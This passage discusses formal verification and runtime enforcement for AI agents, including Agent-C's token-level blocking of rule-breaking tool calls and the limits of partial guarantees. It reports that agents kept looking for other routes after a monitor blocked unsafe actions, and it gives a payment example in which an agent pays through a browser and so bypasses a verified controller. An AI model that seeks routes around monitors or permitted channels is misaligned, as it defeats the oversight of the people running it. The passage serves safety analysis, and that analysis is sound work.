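The strongest evidence that results about the finite model hold for the real system comes from systems that enforce a precise rule. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which blocks tokens during generation so that tool calls cannot break rules about the order of actions. Compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two commercial models from 2025. GPT-5's task score also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted action instead of only rejecting the forbidden one.

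A failed check is useful even when the finite model is inaccurate, because a developer can replay the counterexample on the real component and see whether the failure occurs. A successful check produces no counterexample to replay, so errors in the model do more harm in that case.

The argument against partial guarantees starts from that difference. Dantas and colleagues use the term *false assurance* for a successful check of a formula that doesn't express what people need. Blocking individual actions can also leave most of the problem unsolved. In the study where a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, the agents kept looking for other routes. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 46%.

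That study used two open models on one benchmark, and nobody has repeated its exact result. A later benchmark found a similar gap, with the best agent completing fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all the safety rules. On another benchmark, an agent designed with safety in mind narrowed the gap considerably, so the problem may lie partly in how developers build agents. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating. These include both the 100% compliance and the low rate of safe task completion, so neither side can rely on these figures.

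The payment example suggests that a more useful test is whether the check covers every way the harm could happen. If the controller is the only way to spend money, the four-state proof rules out payments without approval, whatever else the agent does. If the agent also has a web browser with a saved credit card, the proof is still correct, but the agent can pay without ever calling "pay". A developer who describes the result as "no payment through this controller without approval", rather than calling the agent "verified", lets users see that the remaining risk is in payments made outside the controller.
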